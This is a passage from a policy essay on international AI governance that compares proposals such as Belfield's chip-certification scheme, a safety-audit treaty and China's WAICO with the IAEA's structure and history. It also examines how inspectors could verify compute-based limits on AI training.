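Several scholars have worked out in more detail how a body could get states to comply. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield describes four institutions, all of which rely on frontier models needing a very large number of advanced chips for training.

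The first is national regulation of projects that use more than a set amount of compute. A government might require risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres are used. The second is an International AI Agency, which would monitor these national systems and make them consistent. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

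The agency would not need to punish states itself, because under the chip agreement a state that failed certification would lose its supply of chips. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues had proposed a similar link in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), where an international organisation would certify countries and members would restrict trade with those that failed. Linking certification to trade could give nearly every state a strong reason to accept the rules, including states with no influence over them.

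Under Belfield's scheme, an agency modelled on the IAEA could admit any state, but the project that built frontier AI would belong to the United States and its allies. Many governments would see the same problem here that Pakistan's foreign minister saw in a slowdown, since the countries inside the project would keep developing the technology while the agency checked everyone else's compliance. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single state. That comparison seems plausible, but an excluded state is likely to compare the project with one it could join.

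The scheme also depends on a few countries keeping control of the supply of advanced chips. If China made enough of its own and sold them abroad, being refused certification would hurt much less. The agency would therefore need China's cooperation, but China has little reason to support a system whose most powerful project excludes it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews how proposals made since 2023 would build scientific agreement, set standards, audit developers, verify compliance and give states an incentive to join. It then proposes a treaty under which any project above a compute threshold would face audits of the model and of the developer's management and information security. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

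The treaty is conditional because it lets development continue until the institutes find such a risk. Governments could sign it more easily than an immediate ban, since a state that expects AI to prove safe gives up little by agreeing. The main difficulty is that the institutes would have to decide what counts as unacceptable under pressure, with billions of dollars and a possible military advantage at stake.

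This proposal grants clearer binding power over frontier AI than the others, but it would not distribute that power equally. Any state might sign the treaty, while only those with a safety institute could help run it. An international network of such institutes had ten members when governments launched it in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and China did not belong. A treaty like this could give more states a role by funding regional institutes, or by letting all parties vote on the rules the institutes apply.

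### WAICO: from proposal to ratification

China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, at an AI conference in Shanghai. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the proposal as a response to calls from the global South to close the digital divide. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at their summit in South Korea that November, and officials in Beijing announced in June 2026 that they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

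The first 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after the proposal. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that most were African or Asian, but that Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela also signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more signatories. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. These 37 countries are among the 38 founding members that China's foreign ministry counted in November.

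The signatories still had to ratify the agreement. China's legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that ratification showed China's commitment to the organisation's preparatory work and that China would push to get it running, the business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. In early November, WAICO had a founding treaty, a host city and a list of founders, but was not yet operating.

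The agreement establishing WAICO describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Upholding those purposes does not make WAICO part of the UN, although it could later sign an agreement with the UN, as the IAEA did.

The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Members are also to cooperate on AI governance and safe development. The draft that Kazakhstan's government published for comment limited all these activities to civilian purposes, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan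 May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Neither account lists inspection or enforcement as a function.

The best account of WAICO's voting rule is the *Kommersant* article *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) by Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of countries. The article describes the text published in Russia, under which WAICO is open to states and each member has one vote in its council. The council is to decide by consensus or, if it cannot reach one, by a two-thirds majority.

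This fallback removes the veto that pure consensus would give every state. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, 26 of them could pass a decision and 13 could block one. China would have one vote, and a group of small states could outvote China and Russia together. That cannot happen in the Security Council, where both have a veto.

### Is WAICO an all-states body?

On paper, a body open to states, with one vote for each member in its council, meets the definition of an all-states body more fully than the IAEA does, since the IAEA leaves many decisions to a board of 35. The only legal doubt is about admission. An applicant might need the approval of existing members, as it does at the IAEA, and the council could in principle use that power to keep a country out.

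WAICO is far from including every state. Its 38 founders are about a fifth of the UN's members, and even in Africa, the region it most aims to serve, only about a quarter of the 54 states have signed. The United States is outside it, as are Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which all belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. In August 2026, maps showing the two groups as blocs in a "new Cold War" spread online. Kazakhstan was the only country in both, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) by Азаттык Азия, a Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

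Countries have taken sides less firmly than the maps suggest. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch of WAICO and two months later signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for a different institution. Brazil belongs to WAICO and also adheres to the OECD's AI principles. Pakistan helped to found WAICO and then told the Security Council that decisions on AI belong in UN forums. Governments like these seem to be joining whatever is on offer, which commits them to little as long as none of the bodies can impose much on its members.

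One of critics' main complaints about WAICO is that China is using it to shape global technology rules outside the UN, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which cites the Chinese magazine Caixin. UN Secretary-General Guterres did not appear to regard it as a rival, at least in public. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, Xinhua reported. Even so, WAICO's meetings in Shanghai will compete with the UN's for the few diplomats that small states can spare.

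The other complaint is that equal votes will not produce equal influence. Sytnik observes that most states take part in discussing the rules for AI while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards, and asks whether WAICO will change this or mainly extend China's reach. China will host the headquarters and is the only founder with companies close to the frontier of AI. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars) in 2025, by Xinhua's figures. Members that want models, chips or training will mostly have to ask China for them, regardless of how the council votes.

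China's promises so far are fairly modest. Xi offered 5,000 AI training places to developing countries over five years. If China spread them evenly over the 134 members of the G77, each country would get seven or eight a year. That could make a difference to a government with only a few AI specialists, but the places come from one member, and the other members have no vote on them. WAICO would better support the access argument if it had a common fund that the council controlled.

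WAICO currently offers very little protection against cross-border risk. It has no announced power to examine models or data centres, and its members could not examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's even if it did, because the United States has not joined. The IAEA also started with limited powers and far fewer members than it has now, but both nuclear superpowers belonged from the beginning, whereas WAICO has only one of the two leading AI powers. If the United States stays out, another hundred members would make WAICO much more representative but would not give it authority over most frontier AI.

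The table sets the proposals side by side. "Open" in the second column means that any state could join or take part.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Main functions | How it would decide | Would it bind? | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's agency (2023) | UN member states would create it; seats not specified | Inspection, standards or assessment, depending on the model | Not specified | Not specified | Which model to follow |
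| UN advisory body (2024) | Open, for the dialogue; experts on the panel | Assessment, discussion, capacity building | No rule-making votes | No | When to move to a stronger agency |
| Guterres's framework (2026) | Open | Shared safety measures, testing, oversight | Not specified | Not specified | Who would carry out the oversight |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (2026) | Governments, companies, lenders and foundations | Investment in AI capacity | None | No | Who would pay, and how much |
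| Call for Control (2026) | UN member states would explore it; seats not specified | Standards, verification, meetings at capability thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Who would set and test the thresholds |
| Türkiye's UN convention | Open, if it follows usual UN practice | Common rules | For negotiators to settle | Yes, on states that ratify | Whether it would create an organisation |
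| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Not specified | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Not specified | Yes | Which states would control it |
| OpenAI's body or forum (May to July 2026) | US-led; China a member in the May version | Standards, analysis, access to AI | Not specified | Unclear | What US leadership would mean |
| OpenAI's common standards (September 2026) | Governments, with the US setting standards at home first | Measuring capabilities, deciding when to slow or stop | No common body named | Through national laws | How other states would influence the standards |
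| Anthropic's position (2026) | International watchdog, membership not reported | Firm safety regulation | Not reported | Yes, on the aviation model | How national rules would become international |
| Belfield (2025) | Agency could be open; joint project US-led and limited to allies | Certification, chip controls, joint development | IAEA as the model | Yes, through access to chips | Why China would accept it |
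| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | States that sign the treaty; safety institutes oversee it | Audits, with a power to pause | Institutes judge the risk | Yes | The role of states with no institute |
| WAICO (signed 2026) | Open; 38 founders, without the US | Standards, compatible systems, open-source software, capacity building | Consensus, then two-thirds; one vote each | Treaty binds states that ratify; no enforcement role announced | Influence over AI developed outside its members |

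## How does the IAEA share power among its members?

Guterres, OpenAI's leaders and Haydn Belfield have all used the IAEA as a model for AI governance, mainly because it inspects nuclear sites. Every member has a vote in the agency's General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions, including whether a state has broken its promises.

The agency had 181 members in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was a little over 400 million euros a year, and it employed about 2,500 people. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the budget but has one vote in the conference and one on the Board.

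### The conference, the Board and the Director General

The General Conference meets once a year. The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, lets the Conference discuss anything within the agency's scope and make recommendations to the Board or to members. Most of its decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but decisions on money, amendments and suspensions need two-thirds. Many of its powers are powers to refuse; for example, it can send a budget back to the Board but cannot write its own.

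A 35-member Board runs the agency. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most matters, including findings of non-compliance, but setting the size of the budget and appointing a Director General take a two-thirds majority. Abstentions don't count in either case. If all 35 members vote for or against, 18 can pass an ordinary resolution and 12 can block a budget. Members usually look for consensus first, but they can vote if that fails.

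The Director General heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, which includes the inspectors. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the conference's approval, and has authority over the Director General's work. The Statute forbids the Director General and the staff from taking instructions from any government.

| Decision | Board of Governors (35 members) | General Conference (all members) |
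|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Board | Designates 13 members | Elects 22 members |
| Budget | Proposes it, by two-thirds | Approves it or sends it back, by two-thirds |
| Each member's share of the costs | Applies the scale | Sets the scale, by two-thirds |
| New members | Recommends them | Approves them, by simple majority |
| Director General | Appoints, by two-thirds | Approves |
| Non-compliance | Makes the finding and reports it to the UN, by simple majority | No vote |
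| Suspending a member | Recommends it | Decides, by two-thirds |
| Amending the Statute | Comments on the proposal | Approves it by two-thirds; two-thirds of all members must then accept it |

A member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote, unless the conference accepts that the cause was beyond its control.

### Who gets a seat on the Board

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from each of the eight world areas not represented among the ten, which in practice brings the number to 13. A designated seat lasts one year, but the Board nearly always gives it to the same country again. The designated members therefore help to choose their own successors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's seats, recounts Iran's complaint to the conference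 about this "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

In 1973 the designated members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. China got a seat after the conference adopted an amendment in 1984. The list has otherwise changed little, although the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt in 1977 because of apartheid.

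The conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, 11 each year. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The areas covering the Middle East, the rest of Asia and the Pacific share four, and the remaining two rotate between areas. The countries elected in September 2026 included Angola, Honduras, Kuwait and New Zealand, according to 第一财经's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

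Elected members cannot stand again immediately. If all eligible countries took equal turns, each would serve one two-year term about every 14 years. African countries wait longer on average, because about 50 of them share four or five seats.

Twelve members cannot stand for a Board seat, although the Statute proclaims the sovereign equality of all members. A state is eligible only if it belongs to one of the eight areas, and the group of countries representing each area decides whom to admit. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join one. Mayhew reports that the Far East group agreed to admit it only after it announced in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat.

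### From the Baruch Plan to the Statute

The first proposal for international nuclear control would have created a much stronger body than the IAEA. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

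The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The commission kept arguing about inspectors' access and had achieved almost nothing when the UN dissolved it in 1952, by which time the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much more modest plan to the General Assembly in December 1953. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful purposes. No country had to disarm or give up a veto, and poorer countries could expect reactors, training and medical isotopes.

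The United States drafted a statute with seven other countries and then negotiated it in a group of 12, which included the Soviet Union, India and Brazil. The American draft gave ten of the Board's 16 seats to countries that supplied nuclear material or expertise. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, a major uranium producer at the time, replied that there would be no agency without the producers.

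The 12 countries that designed the Board settled on 23 seats, 13 of them designated, and called the result a "delicate balance". Most countries could first vote on the design in 1956, when 86 states met in New York to finalise the Statute. Those states voted down or dropped every proposed change to the formula.

The Statute took effect in July 1957, and African countries soon found that an equal vote did not guarantee them a seat on the Board. In 1961 the conference approved an amendment adding two elected seats, largely to improve African and Middle Eastern representation, but at the same session it again passed over the African candidate for the existing seats. India's representative called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote. The amendment took effect in 1963 and reserved seats for Africa and the Middle East.

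Designated members once held most of the seats and now hold 13 of 35. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to expand the Board to 43 seats, but by 2025 only 68 members had accepted it. It needed 120, and that number rises as new countries join. The amendment also requires the conference to approve a list assigning every member to a geographic area. Approval takes 90 per cent of those voting, so if all 181 members voted, 19 could block it. The list is contentious because it would have to assign Israel to an area, and Arab states have objected to having Israel in theirs.

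### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A country can belong to the IAEA without accepting full inspections. The Statute provides for safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on projects the agency supports and wherever else states request them. The duty to accept safeguards on all nuclear material comes from the separate Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970.

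The NPT divides its parties into two classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries that have the technology promise to help them use it.

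For a country that was not going to build a bomb anyway, this was a reasonable deal. It gained access to nuclear technology and some assurance that its neighbours were not secretly building bombs. The nuclear powers gave up much less. They kept their arsenals, their promise to disarm had no deadline, and they faced fewer future rivals. The treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections, though all five have voluntarily let the agency inspect some civilian sites. Even on these terms, France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

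The countries that would face inspections also wanted more influence over the inspectors. In 1968 a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for more developing countries on the Board. Two years later, the IAEA's members voted 54 to 9 to expand it from 25 seats to 34.

The IAEA and the NPT still have different members. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined the NPT, so the agency inspects only particular facilities there. Bhutan is not an IAEA member but has accepted full safeguards under the treaty. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, more than it has members. Founding an AI agency would likewise be a separate negotiation from getting states to accept inspection, and the agency could open with nearly every country as a member but no right to inspect any of them.

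### Iran's route to the Security Council in 2006

Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the country has not complied, it calls on the country to correct the breach and reports the matter to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Iranian case began in August 2002, when an opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Inspectors visited in 2003, and that November the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the agency for many years. The Board criticised Iran but did not formally find it in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend uranium enrichment. Enrichment makes uranium usable in reactors or, at higher levels, in weapons.

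The talks broke down in August 2005, after Iran restarted work at a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with Russia and China among the 12 members that abstained. The resolution put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran by 27 votes to three, with Russia and China in favour.

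In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. It imposed its first sanctions that December, by a unanimous vote, just over three years after ElBaradei's report. Most of that time went on diplomacy, some of which was useful, since Iran suspended enrichment for part of the period. But the inspectors had set out the main facts by the end of 2003, and the agency's members took nearly two more years to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

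The decision is political because the Board consists of governments. In *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, Rauf (2024) described growing doubts about the Board over its "rampant politicization", factionalism and lack of technical focus. But better technical advice might not have changed the timing in Iran's case, because members delayed mainly to give the talks a chance.

### Where a few states can stop the process

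The Board took the same route with Iran in 2026, but it led to much less. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, the Board had again found Iran in non-compliance, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. It reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution but could not block it, because no Board member has a veto.

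In the Security Council, by contrast, Russia and China can veto action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action there unlikely because both countries opposed the referral. Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed a US proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported that 11 of the Council's 15 members had supported the proposal. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot overturn vetoes.

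The country under inspection can also obstruct the process much earlier, by keeping inspectors out. Iran has not let them return to the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed, and its ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible". The agency can report a refusal, but it cannot itself force a country to let inspectors in.

The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for materials back, which matters little to a country that no longer depends on the agency. The conference can suspend a member that keeps breaking the rules, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of those voting agree. Less than a week after the Board reported Iran, the conference elected Iran to its General Committee, which helps run the meeting, according to *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian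 state outlet. The United States had tried to prevent Iran's election.

Negotiators once found a way around the Security Council veto. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and none could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China dispute that they are legally in force. Keeping the expert panel required a new vote, which a permanent member could still veto. An AI treaty could use the same method by setting penalties in advance and requiring a vote to cancel them.

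### What "an IAEA for AI" could mean

An AI agency that copied only the Statute would give every member a vote on the budget, new members and amendments, and most members an occasional turn on the Board. It would reserve other Board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, which would certainly include the United States and China. Neither would have a veto inside the agency, and smaller countries could outvote them on whether a state had broken its commitments if they held enough Board seats at the time.

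The founders of an AI body would have to choose the formula for seats carefully, because they might not be able to change it. The IAEA's 1999 amendment shows how long an outdated formula can last, and countries' relative strength could shift much faster in AI than in nuclear technology.

The greatest privileges in the nuclear system come from outside the IAEA. The UN Charter gives five countries a veto over sanctions, and the NPT lets the same five keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. An AI agency would not need to copy the NPT's two classes of states, and copying them would come close to the "gatekeeping" that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about.

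Copying the NPT would also put most of the inspectors in the wrong places. The treaty aims to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it directs inspections at countries that don't have one. An AI agency meant to prevent accidents with the most capable models would first need access to the United States and China, where companies build most of them, but under NPT-style rules those are the two countries that could refuse inspections.

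## Could inspectors check AI the way the IAEA checks nuclear material?

Much of an IAEA inspector's work is comparing the nuclear material that a country has declared with the material on site. An AI inspectorate would also need something to count. In most proposals this is compute, because training a frontier model currently takes thousands of specialised chips.

### How nuclear safeguards work

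A country that accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material starts by reporting to the IAEA how much it has and where, and giving the agency the design of each nuclear plant. According to the IAEA, the country must send the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then visit to check the initial report and confirm that the plant matches its design.

Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, then count items, weigh them and measure their radiation. They also send samples to laboratories for more exact measurement. The accounts rarely balance at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent comes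 to 8 kg.

IAEA inspectors rely on seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements around it, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors regularly in the field in 2022, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency checked about 27,900 seals in 2021.

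Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can detect tiny particles of uranium and work out how enriched it is. These traces can contradict a declaration even after the material is gone, and they were central to the Board's 2025 finding against Iran.

### Why 8 kilograms matters

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

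The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than reactor fuel.

With these figures, the agency can set a testable goal. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* recounts that in 1977 an advisory group set numbers for four things: the quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the chance of detecting a loss and the chance of a false alarm. An inspector can then ask how likely the agency is to notice 8 kg of missing plutonium in time, and how often it would raise a false alarm.

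The 8 kg figure is partly a convention. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so its members have a financial reason to keep the higher figure. Skilled designers can use less plutonium than beginners, but physics limits how much less, and the agency has been able to plan around the same figures for decades.

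### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and found Iraq's declared material in order. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

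The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had few means of checking whether it was complete. Routine inspections covered only the places where the agency expected declared material to pass. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards.

Under the protocol, a country must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can also take samples at places the country has not declared.

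With this access, the agency may be able to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. But the protocol applies only where governments accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The agency also can't draw this conclusion about the five recognised nuclear powers, where its findings cover only selected facilities, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

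From its first day, an AI agency would have to check the chips that countries declared and look for any they had not declared.

### The case for counting compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why inspectors might start with compute. The board advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the UN Scientific Panel on AI.

Models are hard to inspect directly. Even their developers don't fully understand how they work inside, so they cannot prove to outsiders that a model will behave safely. Data and algorithms are hard to track because people can copy them. Chips are physical objects, and the board gives five reasons to focus on them:

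- Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute.
- Large data centres are easy to detect.
- Governments can withhold chips, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.
- Inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Few companies make or own the most advanced chips, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of them.

Chips, however, are less like plutonium than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since they make the dangerous product but also do a great deal of harmless work. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are a closer match for plutonium. But weights are a computer file that can be copied, so inspectors cannot track them by mass or be sure they have sealed the only copy.

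Under one of the board's proposals, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would check that notice before giving the developer access, much as banks check customers' identities. The system would show who was training frontier models and where, and the board considers it technically feasible. It would cover only large training runs at first. If a developer used its own data centres, inspectors would have to check the notice because there would be no outside supplier to do so.

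The other proposal is to build checks into the hardware. A device in or beside a chip could confirm that a training run stayed within agreed limits without revealing the model. This would help the United States and China if they could not find an auditor both trusted. But experts disagree about whether it can work. The most optimistic told the board that getting the devices into production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible.

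### Which methods work now?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight detailed proposals for checking AI agreements. They divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory and finding undeclared chips. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors could monitor declared sites and, as a last resort, have the power cut off. New chips are traceable because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

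Finding undeclared chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so an agency with more staff and legal powers should do better. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

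The table combines this review with the UN board's brief and more recent work.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use; automatic recognition is a prototype |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most chips | In use, with gaps |
| Inspectors and cameras at data centres | Which chips are there and whether they are running | Routine at nuclear sites; proposed for AI |
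| Independent model evaluation | What a model can do | In use, where developers agree |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test, without revealing the model | Built into recent chips; not secure against every government |
| Mathematical proof of how a model was trained | Whether a developer described a run correctly | Prototypes tested on small models |
| Power and network meters added to existing chips | Roughly how a data centre is using its chips | Proposed |
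| Checks built into new chips | Whether a run stayed within agreed limits | Proposed |
| Data centres that rival states build and guard together | Results that both sides can trust | Proposed |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, if they had the political will and the monitored countries cooperated. But most of the methods it reviewed needed years of research first. The technical tools were still not ready to deploy by December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert.

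Without those tools, a treaty to stop large training runs would probably require governments to close data centres and have inspectors and satellites confirm that they stayed closed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) includes this fallback, requiring owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. This is technically simple but very expensive, because the same chips run services that people use every day. Better tools would let more of them stay on.

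### A threshold that drifts

Like the IAEA's inspections, a limit based on compute needs a numerical threshold. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ operations and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

Any compute limit governments choose will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that the largest training runs had probably passed that level. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. If *r* is 3, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. Developers could then train a model with that capability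 while staying well below a limit of 10²⁶.

The factor of three comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The latest published estimate, which Tadepalli (2026) pooled from four measurements in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is a little lower, at about 2.5 a year. That gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, with a range from 2.8 × 10²⁵ down to 2.3 × 10²³. However, Tadepalli's main measurement concerns the compute needed to run a model, while a limit on training depends on the compute needed to train one.

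Estimates of training efficiency alone vary even more:

- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran small experiments that imply a factor of about 1.9 a year, if the gains they found from better data and better models multiply.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six.
- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and 50.

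The next table shows the effect each rate would have after three years. The last column assumes a 100-day training run in which each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Operations needed after three years | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 10²⁶ (today) | 29,000 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
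| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| Assumed rate | 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| Anson Ho | 10 | 10²³ | 30 |

At any of these rates, a data centre that satellites can reliably find today would shrink within three years to a size they might miss. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have many more sites to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is similar to the number of sites the IAEA covers. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

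The older rates may also be too low. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that since early 2026 OpenAI's models had been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster than before. This is a good reason not to write an old rate into a treaty, though it doesn't give a new efficiency rate, because some of the acceleration could come from larger training runs.

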